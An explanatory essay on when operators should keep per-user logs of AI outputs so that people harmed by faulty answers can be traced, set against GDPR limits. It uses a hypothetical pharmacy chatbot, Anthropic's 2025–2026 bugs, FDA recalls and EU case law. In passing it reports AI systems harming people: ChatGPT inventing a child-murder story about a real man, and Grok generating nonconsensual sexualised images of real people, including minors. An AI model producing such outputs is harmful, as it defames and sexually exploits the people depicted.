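# User privacy and the tracing of people harmed by AI outputs

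## Why correcting an AI system's mistakes can require knowing who received them

Organisations use AI systems to answer questions, draft documents and make or support decisions about people, and some of their outputs are wrong. When a fault affects many outputs, the operator can usually repair the software without knowing who used it. Remediation, or repairing the consequences, involves notifying people, correcting what they read or what someone decided about them, and compensating them for losses. It often depends on traceability, the ability to work back from a known fault to the people who received faulty outputs. Traceability depends on records about people, but data protection law requires organisations to keep few such records and delete them early.

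Someone other than the user may need help. For example, a parent may ask a chatbot about a child's medicine, or a bank clerk may ask a system to score a loan applicant. The term "affected person" covers anyone harmed by an output, whether they are the user who received it or the subject of a description or decision it contains. Records normally lead only to the user, so the child in the first example can usually be found only through the parent.

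### What an AI log contains

A log is a file or database to which software adds an entry each time something happens. For a chatbot, an entry might hold the time, the model version, the user's question, the answer and an account number, but it can hold much more. Christakis (2026) compared the published policies and interfaces of five chatbot services in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* His definition of interaction data includes uploaded files, voice recordings, IP addresses, device identifiers, stored "memories" about the user and the flags that safety software attaches to a conversation.

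Operators can do much useful logging without tracking individuals, such as counting requests and errors per hour or studying conversations in bulk. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studies conversations in bulk with a system called Clio. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio anonymises and aggregates information and extracts only general patterns. Such a tool might show that many people had asked about a certain drug, but it could not produce a list of those people. To do that, an operator needs a per-user output log, which is a stored record that links the system's outputs to the user who received them, directly or through a code. The retention period is the time between writing an entry in such a log and deleting it.

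### From faulty output to corrected person

Suppose a pharmacy chatbot has 200,000 users. A faulty release is live for 10 days and gives 100 wrong dosage answers a day, 1,000 in total, to 800 different users. The pharmacy withdraws the release without noticing the fault, then discovers it 40 days later. By then the wrong answers are 40 to 50 days old, and the 800 users who received them, one in every 250, may have acted on them or passed them on.

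The pharmacy first has to detect the fault. A pharmacist may notice an odd dose, a user may complain, or a routine test may fail. Detection doesn't require a list of users, though it is faster if staff can look at real conversations.

The pharmacy then has to define the faulty outputs with a rule that picks out the 1,000 wrong answers from everything else the release produced. "All answers from those 10 days" would be a poor rule if most of the answers were fine. A better one would specify the release, the drugs concerned and the error, such as adult doses in answers about children. To apply it, the pharmacy needs the answers themselves or a dependable way to recreate them. Rerunning old questions through the old release is not dependable, even if the pharmacy kept the questions, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce the right dose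 one day and the wrong dose the next.

Without a per-user record, a company can't identify everyone who received a wrong answer. Suppose the pharmacy had kept every answer but removed the account numbers. It could print all 1,000 wrong answers and still not know who had read them. Sign-in records, if it had any, might narrow 200,000 users down to those who opened the chatbot during the 10 days, and a public appeal might bring in a few people with screenshots, but neither would identify all 800 recipients.

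A log that the operator has already deleted fails at the same point. Christakis found that one major provider stores consumer chats for 30 days, or for five years if the user agrees to let the company train on them. With a 30-day retention period, the pharmacy would have deleted its last relevant entry 10 days before anyone went looking.

The remaining work is to reach people and correct what they learned. Reaching them requires a working address or telephone number, which can be in the account records instead of the log. Correcting what they learned also requires knowing what the faulty answer said. A user who read double the correct figure needs different advice from one who read half of it, so a log showing only that an account received a faulty answer would be enough for a warning but not for much of a correction.

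If the pharmacy doesn't know who received the mistake, it can still write to every user. But only one in 250 messages would reach someone affected, and 199,200 people would receive a false alarm about their medicine.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic faced the early part of this chain in the summer of 2025, when three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's account, published on 17 September.

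The bug with the best published figures was a routing fault. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

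On 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip began putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into computer code. The problem lasted until 28 August on two Opus models and until 2 September on Sonnet 4. New code from the same day also triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, where it reversed the change on 4 September, and suspected that it affected two other models. McAllister does not say what share of requests either problem affected.

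Anthropic was slow to diagnose the three bugs because its tests were not sensitive enough, the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody immediately connected a jump in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change. Privacy controls also delayed the diagnosis. Anthropic said these controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", particularly when users have not reported those interactions as feedback, so engineers could not examine the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The software developer Willison (2025) highlighted this privacy problem and admitted that he had not appreciated how much the mixture of platforms complicated matters.

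The controls restricted access, but nothing in McAllister's account suggests that Anthropic had deleted the conversations. Engineers could still study the ones that users had sent in. They also knew from detailed traffic figures that about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Calculating that figure required counting users and not just requests, so the company presumably had some record tying misrouted requests to accounts. It might therefore have been able to list the people affected by the routing fault without reading any conversations, because the server that handled a request was enough to mark the answer as suspect. The pharmacy is in a harder position, because if its release gave right and wrong doses from the same servers, only the text of the answers distinguishes them.

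The 30% figure also shows why a share of requests should not be treated as a share of people. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users got several bad answers in a row while others got none.

The compiler bug made the faulty outputs hard to define. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, where they reversed the change as a precaution. Anthropic could not establish which Sonnet 4 answers the bug had affected, if any, so nobody could have listed the recipients, however good the account records were. The published dates also differed. Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dated a fault in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, a day later at each end than McAllister's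 dates for the Haiku 3.5 bug. That difference hardly matters for a general notice about answer quality, but if the pharmacy set its window one day too short, it would miss 100 wrong dosage answers.

Anthropic informed its users through the status page and the postmortem, neither of which mentions messages to the particular people affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that Anthropic also promised better tools for debugging user-submitted reports without sacrificing privacy.

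A later episode was remedied without tracing anyone. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic attributed a new run of complaints to three product changes made in March and April. It credited the users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible, and it reset usage limits for all subscribers. A blanket remedy makes sense when the loss is modest and the same benefit is worth something to everyone, but no equivalent exists for people given a wrong dose.

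### Identified, pseudonymised and anonymous data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs how organisations handle personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Its data minimisation principle requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation principle lets them keep data that identify people only as long as that purpose requires. It is hard to judge what is necessary for correcting a mistake that nobody has discovered yet.

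How the GDPR applies to a log depends on how closely the entries are tied to people. If the pharmacy stores a name or e-mail address beside each answer, the data are identified. If it replaces the name with a code and separately keeps the secret or table that reverses the code, the data are pseudonymised, and that secret or table is the linking key. The GDPR still applies to pseudonymised data, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) states that data remain personal if someone can link them back to an individual with additional information, even when another party keeps that information.

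The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but the standard for anonymity is high. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, require the chance of identifying someone to be insignificant in reality, though not necessarily zero, taking account of the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Removing names may not achieve this. The board gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the two details together identify that person. A chatbot question that mentions an age, a rare illness and a small town could identify someone in the same way.

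The draft guidelines also make anonymity depend on who holds the data. A hospital may send patient excerpts to an independent research institute that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's means of identifying people, not the hospital's. This is slightly at odds with the unqualified statement of 2025, but the result is the same for an operator that holds both its own log and its own linking key. The pharmacy's log entries are personal data, and the GDPR applies to them, as long as the pharmacy can trace them to users. If it loses that ability, the GDPR no longer applies, but the pharmacy can no longer find the 800.

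EU legislators are reconsidering parts of the GDPR, though probably not this one. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations over the final text were still to come.

### How much to keep

Some argue that providers should keep very little, because stored conversations are themselves a danger. Christakis points out that people confide health symptoms, legal strategies and emotional crises to chatbots, and that every provider he studied reserves the right to have humans read conversations. For sensitive subjects, he proposes a "Sealed Mode" with strict retention and minimal human access. Businesses can already buy something similar. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents,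 Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes an Anthropic offering that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. However, monitoring for misuse is different from checking doses, so it could miss a wrong dose that looks like any other answer.

The opposite view is that operators should keep complete records, since nobody can investigate or repair a harm that has left no trace. The difficulties Anthropic's engineers faced only partly support this view, because they lacked permission to look, rather than records to look at.

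A compromise is to keep the records but separate them from people's identities. The EDPB's 2025 explainer gives an example much like the pharmacy, in which a company offers an app that gives medical advice. Its quality-control staff check the advice against medical guidelines using only coded data. In the rare case where a patient needs to be told about incorrect advice, they send the code and a message to another team, which has the full user information and notifies the patient. The quality-control staff never learn who the patient is, but the log remains personal data because the company as a whole can still identify them. If the log is deleted too soon, the second team won't be able to tell whom to notify.

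## Deciding which harms call for tracing individuals

A per-user output log is worth its privacy risk only if it would help correct a harm that the operator could not correct another way. The operator has to judge this in advance, because once it discovers a fault, it is too late to record who received the earlier outputs. It can work through five questions for each harm its system could plausibly cause.

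1. How severe is the harm if someone acts on the output? If the worst likely result is annoyance or a few wasted minutes, the operator can stop here and keep no log for this purpose.
2. Can anyone reverse it? A benefits office can pay money it owes, but nobody can undo an overdose. If a harm is irreversible, a list of recipients is most valuable before they act. Afterwards it helps only with treatment and compensation.
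3. How long does a correction stay useful? The operator should compare this period with the time it would probably need to discover the fault.
4. Would the recipient notice the fault unaided? If most people would, a good complaints process may be enough.
5. Would a notice to everyone do? It might, if affected people could recognise themselves and the rest could safely ignore it.

The case for tracing is strong when the harm is serious, help would still be useful after the operator discovers the fault, most recipients would not notice the fault themselves, and a general notice would fail. Meeting these conditions shows only that a log would be useful. Whether the GDPR counts the log as necessary is a separate legal question.

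### Five harms compared

| Harm | Severity and reversibility | Correction useful until | Would the recipient notice? | Would a notice to everyone do? | Trace individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Can be grave and permanent | The treatment ends | Often not | Rarely | Yes |
| Wrong benefit or hiring decision | Serious, partly reversible | Arrears or a new decision are no longer possible | They see the refusal but not the fault | Poorly | Yes, through case files |
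| Wrong voting information | A lost vote, irreversible | Polls close | Often not | Usually | Rarely |
| Insecure generated code | Trivial to grave, fixable until someone exploits it | The code goes out of use | Often not | Yes, with a checking tool | Only for exceptional flaws |
| Poor but harmless answer | Minor | Hardly matters | Usually | Yes | No |

The value of tracing people who received wrong medical advice varies with the medicine. If the pharmacy chatbot gave a parent the wrong daily dose of an epilepsy drug, the child could still be taking it when the pharmacy discovered the fault 40 days later. A week's course of antibiotics would have ended more than a month earlier, so a call would come too late to correct the dose, though it could still prompt a check-up or support a claim for compensation.

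When a faulty system rejects someone for a benefit or a job, that person rarely learns why, so complaints would miss many victims. A general invitation to reapply would put the work on people who have already lost out. Tracing is easier here than with a chatbot, because the benefits office or employer already has a file on each applicant. If it kept the inputs, and the system gives the same score for the same input, staff can rerun every case through the corrected system and find those whose result changes. The log needs to include case numbers, because the system's user is the caseworker, and a log organised only by user would lead to the caseworker instead of the applicant. Employers have less time than benefits offices, because an employer that has filled the job can offer little more than money or another interview, whereas a benefits office can pay arrears a year later.

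Wrong voting information can make someone miss their chance to vote, which nobody can restore after the polls close. If the error concerns the date of polling day, the operator can send the correct date to every user in the area without knowing who asked. The date is the same for all of them, and reading it does no harm to people who already knew it. Tracing would help only where the answer depended on personal circumstances, such as whether someone with a criminal conviction could register, and a log of those questions would be unusually sensitive.

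A list of users who received insecure code might include nearly every customer. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reported tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The figure was 51% for an older Opus model and around 30% for OpenAI's models. If everyday tasks resembled Veracode's and were independent, a user who gave Opus 4.7 five tasks would have a 97% chance of receiving at least one vulnerability.

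Many of those users would not notice the flaws. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice developers won't catch them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quoted a Reddit user who said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but goes unnoticed in automated pipelines. A scanner that customers run on their own code is a better remedy than a list of affected users, because it also finds faulty code that a colleague has copied. Tracing makes more sense for a rare flaw that attackers are already exploiting, when a delay of a few days could do serious harm.

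### Remedies that need no per-user log

A public notice, on a status page or in the news, can reach people whose address the operator doesn't have, including those who heard the faulty answer second-hand. But it helps only those who see it and realise it applies to them.

Writing to every user requires contact details but no record of answers. Whether the pharmacy should do it depends on how the unaffected users, 249 in every 250, would react. If the message gave the correct opening hours of a clinic, they would lose a few seconds. A warning about doses is riskier, because some people might stop taking a medicine they were taking correctly. If one in 100 of the 199,200 unaffected users did so, 1,992 people would stop, about two and a half times the 800 who received wrong answers. Even if the message helped all 800, and stopping a medicine were only as dangerous as taking the wrong dose, the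 message would do more harm than good once about 0.4% of the unaffected users stopped.

People may also ignore a general message, especially if they have had several that didn't concern them. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is weak evidence of this. After the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in March 2026, it added startup notices and a visible selector to tell users they could change it. Most didn't, according to Anthropic, though some of them may have read the notices and been happy with the default.

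A self-check tool lets people find out whether a fault affected them. The pharmacy could publish a page where a parent enters the drug, the child's age and the dose that the chatbot gave, and learns whether the dose was wrong. The page wouldn't need to store anything. It would also make a message to all users less alarming, because the 249 could quickly rule themselves out. But it only works if parents saved the answer or remember it accurately.

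Individual complaints are easy to collect and can include details that no log would contain, such as what the user did next. They work best for obvious faults, because someone who gave a child the wrong dose without any visible effect, for example, has no reason to complain.

Crediting every user saves the operator from working out who lost what. That would have been laborious after the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, because the three changes that Anthropic blamed affected different groups of users at different times. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning setting. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. By 20 April it had reversed or fixed all three. On 23 April it reset all subscribers' usage limits,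 and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* described the reset as compensation.

The reset compensated well for one of the losses, because Anthropic believes the bug in idle sessions also made users reach their limits faster. It did less for people who had spent hours on poor code, and presumably nothing for the customers who told reporters they had already cancelled. It also could not repair insecure code that a customer had already put into use. Nolan found that Anthropic's admission had done little to calm its customers. But much of their anger was about the weeks in which the company had implied that users were largely to blame, and a list of affected accounts wouldn't have helped with that.

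### How the FDA scales a recall

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules for deciding how hard a firm should look for people who have a faulty product. In a recall, the firm removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law. *General Provisions*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines correction to include repairing the product, relabeling it or monitoring patients, without anyone returning the product. Correction is the part of this model that fits AI, since nobody can return an answer they have read.

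The FDA starts with the hazard. Its evaluation covers how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and its immediate or long-range consequences, as FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* sets out. The agency then assigns one of three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious health consequences or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
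- Class III: the product is not likely to harm anyone's health.

What the firm has to do depends on more than the class. Under the rule on recall strategy, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, firms and the FDA also consider how easily people can identify the product, how obvious the defect is to them, how much of the product remains unused, and whether essential products will stay available. An AI operator can adapt most of this list. For example, a wrong dose is still "unused" until the parent gives it to the child.

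The strategy then sets the depth of the recall, or how far down the distribution chain it extends, whether to wholesalers, retailers or consumers. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), the firm notifies its direct customers, who notify theirs, until the recall reaches that depth. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need to know who bought the medicine.

AI systems often have a similar chain. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If the pharmacy got its chatbot from a provider, the provider could tell the pharmacy which release was faulty and when it was live, and only the pharmacy would need to know which patients had used that release. This protects privacy considerably better, but it fails if the deployer has kept no record of who used the system.

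The FDA's manual also calls for notices to identify the product precisely, including any lot number, and to explain the hazard and what to do. A chatbot answer has no lot number, but an operator could print a release number and date beneath each one. Anyone who had saved an answer could then compare it with a public notice, even if the operator had kept no log. But the FDA reserves public warnings for urgent situations in which other ways of preventing use appear inadequate, so it does not treat them as an easy substitute for contacting people.

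Firms also have to find out whether a recall is working. In an effectiveness check, the firm contacts some or all of the consignees, a term that covers anyone who received, bought or used the product, to verify that they got the notice and acted on it. The strategy specifies one of five levels:

| Level | Share of consignees to contact |
|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, decided case by case |
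| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | No checks |

If the pharmacy had a list of its 800 affected users, it would contact all of them at Level A, 80 at Level C and 16 at Level D. Without the list, it could only sample from its 200,000 users, and a random sample of 80 would have about a 73% chance of missing every affected user. Makers of physical products face a similar problem. FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, an older part of the manual, accepts that a firm may be unable to check a recall that extends to consumers.

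### When the person harmed is not a user

A complete list of the people who received an AI output can still omit the person it could harm most. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024), which discusses false statements that language models make about people, opens with a possible example involving Binns himself. A clickbait website quoted him as a Cambridge professor on whether AI could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane as Hagrid in Harry Potter films. Binns is a professor at Oxford and didn't recall speaking to the site. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model invented the quotation. If so, the model's user log would lead to whoever ran the website, but not to its readers or to Binns, who found out because someone showed him the article.

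Binns and Edwards argue that such a victim probably cares less about damages than about stopping strangers from receiving the same falsehood. AI companies have tended to offer filters that block a person's name, but these can miss other references to that person and can also block harmless answers. Researchers are working on ways to remove or edit what a model has learned about someone, but it is unclear whether these methods could handle the number of people who might ask. All of these measures affect only future outputs, so they would not correct the belief of an employer who had already read the falsehood and believed it.

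The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, raised the question of whether to notify people who have already read a false output. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, though it included his real home town and the right number of sons. Holmen discovered it only because he asked, and OpenAI sent him a template reply, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed with Norway's data protection authority. The organisation asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. The heading of another request calls for OpenAI to notify all recipients of the output, but the text beneath it asks only for a temporary limit on the use of Holmen's data. The case was still pending 20 months later,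 according to noyb's website.

To notify those recipients, OpenAI would have to search its stored answers for Holmen's name and look up the accounts that received them. Asking the model again would not work. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* described failed attempts to reproduce the story and noted that, without the full chat history, nobody could tell whether Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced it. A search of stored answers might show that nobody else had received the story, which would also be useful to know. The search would be much less reliable for someone who shares a name with thousands of people.

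Some readers cannot be found through accounts because people can use a search engine without signing in. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court found that Google's AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, a ruling that Google contests. A correction that appears whenever someone searches for those publishers could reach readers whom user logs would not identify.

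Images are harder to search because they can show a person without including a name. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit images with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Users began asking it to undress people in photographs, which led to millions of nonconsensual sexualised images, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

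In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over sexualised images of themselves. One mother recalled learning from the police that the images involved xAI, a company she had never heard of (The Washington Post, 2026, *Teens allege Musk's Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors*). The teenagers allege that someone made the images with a separate app powered by xAI's model (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). If so, xAI's customer records might lead only to the app. The proposed class consists of people who were "reasonably identifiable" in Grok's sexualised images (Dey, 2026, *Tennessee minors sue Musk's xAI, alleging Grok generated sexual images of them*), and no list of accounts could define that group.

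A user log can help a company trace the person who made an image, but the company may want to sue that person rather than help them. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). To find the person in the picture, the company needs a record that links each output to the photograph it came from. A stranger could take a photo from someone else's post on X and alter it on the same platform (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). In such cases, a link to the source post would often lead to the victim's account.

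That link helps only if the company acts on it. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her beneath a photo she had posted, so X could presumably have linked the images to her. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she also alleges that after she reported the images, they disappeared from her view but stayed visible to everyone else. No court has tested her claims yet.

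There may be no source post if the abuser uploads a photo from elsewhere, such as the yearbook and homecoming photos described in the Tennessee lawsuit. An operator could store a digital fingerprint of each uploaded photo and compare it with a copy that a victim supplies, but the victim would first have to suspect that something had happened and guess which photo the abuser had used. Face matching across every output might find people who suspect nothing, but it would create a biometric index of people who never signed up for the service. A log that staff can search by name poses a similar risk, because anyone with access could look up what users had asked about a neighbour. An operator could reduce these risks by searching only when the person concerned asks, but it would then miss victims who never learn that the output exists.

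## What the GDPR allows an operator to keep

A log can be unlawful even if it would help people. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must have its justification before it stores the first entry. The pharmacy is the controller for its chatbot, even if another company supplies the software and runs the servers.

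### Whether "we may need to warn you later" is a purpose

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. The wording of the purpose affects every later step, because the purpose determines which data the pharmacy needs and how long it may keep them.

There is a good argument that "we may need to warn you later" is too vague a purpose. Any output might turn out to be wrong, so the phrase would justify keeping every output for as long as the pharmacy exists. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, Europe's data protection authorities gave "future research" and "IT-security purposes" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. Under the GDPR's preamble, controllers also should not retain personal data solely to be able to react to potential requests. That line concerns people who ask to see their data,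 but a sceptical regulator could apply the same reasoning to faults that may never occur.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has been more sympathetic to error correction than this suggests. Its main ruling on the subject involved Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. According to the legal publisher Lexxion, Digi had a technical problem in April 2018 and copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing. In September 2019 an ethical hacker broke into that database and told the company, which reported the breach to Hungary's data protection authority. The authority fined Digi 100 million forints. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that the fine was for keeping identifiable customer data for almost a year and a half after the tests had served their purpose.

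Digi appealed, which led to the CJEU's judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* in October 2022. The Court did not object in principle to Digi creating the database. A controller may copy customer data to run tests and correct errors if that use is compatible with the purpose for which it first collected the data. The Court saw a concrete link between Digi's use and the original purpose, since errors could harm the service customers were paying for. But the storage limitation principle did not allow Digi to keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required.

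*Digi* only partly supports the pharmacy's case. Digi already knew about its technical problem when it made the copy, so its reason for keeping the data would end once the problem was fixed, whereas the pharmacy would be storing data in case it later discovers a fault. The Court also noted that nothing in the file suggested Digi's data were sensitive, but questions about medicines clearly are.

A less famous ruling from 2019, on security cameras in a Romanian block of flats, deals better with the uncertainty. The Court held that a controller's interest must be present and effective, not hypothetical, when the processing takes place, but it did not require that someone had already endangered people or property. By analogy, the pharmacy wouldn't have to wait for the first overdose, but it should have evidence that wrong doses are a real risk, such as the error rate in its own tests. The EDPB's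 example of a medical advice app, in which staff use a code to reach a patient who received incorrect advice, also suggests that regulators accept this kind of purpose. The example is weak authority because the board was explaining pseudonymisation, not ruling on purposes.

The bare phrase "we may need to warn you later" would therefore probably fail, but a narrower one could pass. The pharmacy might state its purpose as "to identify and contact users who received a dosage answer that we later find to be wrong, for up to 90 days after the answer". It can check this wording by asking whether an outsider could use it to pick out entries that don't belong in the log. An outsider could remove every answer about opening hours and every dosage answer more than 90 days old, whereas the bare phrase would give them no grounds to remove any entry.

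The operator of a general-purpose chatbot has more difficulty meeting this test, because it can't list in advance the subjects on which a mistake would be dangerous. It could use software to pick out medical, legal and financial answers and log only those, but the log would then be a collection of its users' most sensitive conversations.

### A legal basis under Article 6

Article 6 lists six legal bases, and the controller needs at least one. A legal obligation is the firmest basis where one exists. It has to come from EU or national law, so a company policy or a contract with a supplier is not enough. It also covers only what that law requires. The AI Act's minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk systems could supply such an obligation. National pharmacy law may also require records of some kinds of advice, so the pharmacy should check that first.

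Most of the other legal bases are poor grounds for keeping logs. The Court of Justice accepts that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to performing that contract, and a chatbot can answer questions without a log. Consent is possible, but users can withdraw it at any time, and those who refused would get no warning. Protecting someone's vital interests might justify an urgent call once the pharmacy had found the fault, but hardly the three months of routine logging beforehand.

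That leaves legitimate interests as a legal basis. Winau (2023), in *Areas of Tension in the Application of AI and Data Protection Law*, explains that the processing must be necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, and that the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned must not override that interest. Winau points out that the controller has to weigh these case by case, which makes the rule flexible but also uncertain and difficult to build into software. Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks, so a benefits office would have to rely on its public task or a legal obligation instead.

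### The extra condition for health and beliefs

The pharmacy cannot rely on legitimate interests alone, because Article 9 prohibits processing certain sensitive data unless one of its own exceptions applies. These data include information about a person's health, religious beliefs, political opinions and sex life. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when they order medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. A parent's question about a child's epilepsy drug is even more clearly health data.

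The pharmacy's best exception is the one for providing health care. It applies if the processing has a basis in EU or national law or in a contract with a health professional, and if someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for it. So the pharmacy should put a pharmacist in charge of the log. It would also have to argue that correcting bad advice is part of giving care. That seems reasonable, though a court might distinguish between correcting one patient's treatment and keeping records on every patient in case one needs a correction. EU countries can add their own conditions for health data, so the answer may vary by country.

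An operator with no health professionals would usually need explicit consent to keep health data. Users can consent when they describe their own symptoms, and parents can generally consent for a young child, but when a user asks about an adult sister's depression, the sister hasn't consented. The exception for legal claims may help with a particular dispute, but it is a poor reason to keep every user's medical questions in case someone sues.

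In 2023, in a case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's prohibition. An operator that logs every conversation with a general-purpose chatbot in full should therefore assume that Article 9 applies to the whole log.

### A legitimate-interests assessment for the pharmacy

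Suppose the pharmacy proposes to log only its dosage answers. Each entry would hold the time, the software release, the drug, the age and weight the parent gave, the dose in the answer, and a code in place of the account number. A separate team would hold the key that links codes to accounts. The pharmacy would delete each entry after 90 days. Suppose also that 40,000 of its 200,000 users ask about doses in a typical 90-day period.

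The pharmacy wants to correct dangerous advice and limit its liability, and its users and their children have an interest in avoiding poisoning. The law lets the pharmacy count the children's interest even though they aren't its users. To show that the risk is real, the pharmacy should record how often its tests find wrong doses and how severe the errors are.

Necessity is where careless proposals tend to fail. The pharmacy has to ask whether it could achieve the same result with less intrusion, and it has three serious alternatives:

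- It could write to all its users, at the risk of frightening some of them off a correct dose.
- It could publish a self-check page, which would miss parents who don't see it or who misremember the answer.
- It could store the answers on the parent's own phone, where the app would compare them with a published list of faults. This is the most awkward alternative for the pharmacy, because it might work nearly as well. It would fail for people who use the website, change phones or remove the app.

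The pharmacy would struggle to defend a central log if almost everyone used the app, but it would have a decent case for keeping one if many people used the website.

The operator must also show that it needs each item in the entry. Without the dose, it couldn't tell who received a wrong answer. It needs the age and weight because a dose that is right for a teenager may be dangerous for a toddler. It doesn't need a voice recording, an IP address, a precise location or the rest of the conversation, in which the parent may have mentioned a divorce or a lost job. *Digi* supports this item-by-item approach. *The CJEU Delves into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* (2022), an academic case note, describes the Court as stressing a "granular necessity of processing".

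The final step is to weigh the pharmacy's interests against those of the people in the log. One argument against the log is that the data concern health and often children. A leak could embarrass people or lead to them losing a job, and curious employees might look up their neighbours. Another is that most entries will never help anyone. In the earlier example, the pharmacy would have held records on 40,000 people to reach 800, or one in 50. Logging all its users would have been much worse, at one in 250.

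The law also takes account of what people reasonably expect. Someone who asks a pharmacist for advice would probably expect the pharmacy to be able to call back about a mistake, but it is less clear whether they would expect this of a chatbot. Christakis cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots, so the pharmacy can't assume that a line in its privacy policy has shaped anyone's expectations. A short notice beside the chat box would be better. Article 13 in any case requires the pharmacy to tell users the purpose, the legal basis, the interests it relies on and the retention period.

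A phone call may still prevent grave harm, and the separate key and 90-day limit make misuse of the log less likely. The assessment should therefore favour keeping entries for long-term medicines. The case is much weaker for short courses of antibiotics, because a call would usually come too late. The pharmacy could keep those entries for less time or leave them out.

Article 21 also lets users object to the pharmacy's processing of their data on grounds relating to their particular situation. The pharmacy must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. For example, an actor who fears tabloid interest in a child's illness might have grounds to object.

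### A time limit and an impact assessment

The Court of Justice dealt with open-ended storage again in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). Max Schrems, an Austrian activist, had sued Meta over its use of his data for personalised advertising. The Court held that data minimisation bars a social network from using all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. In *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, Thomas Helbing reads the ruling as requiring a time limit on the processing.

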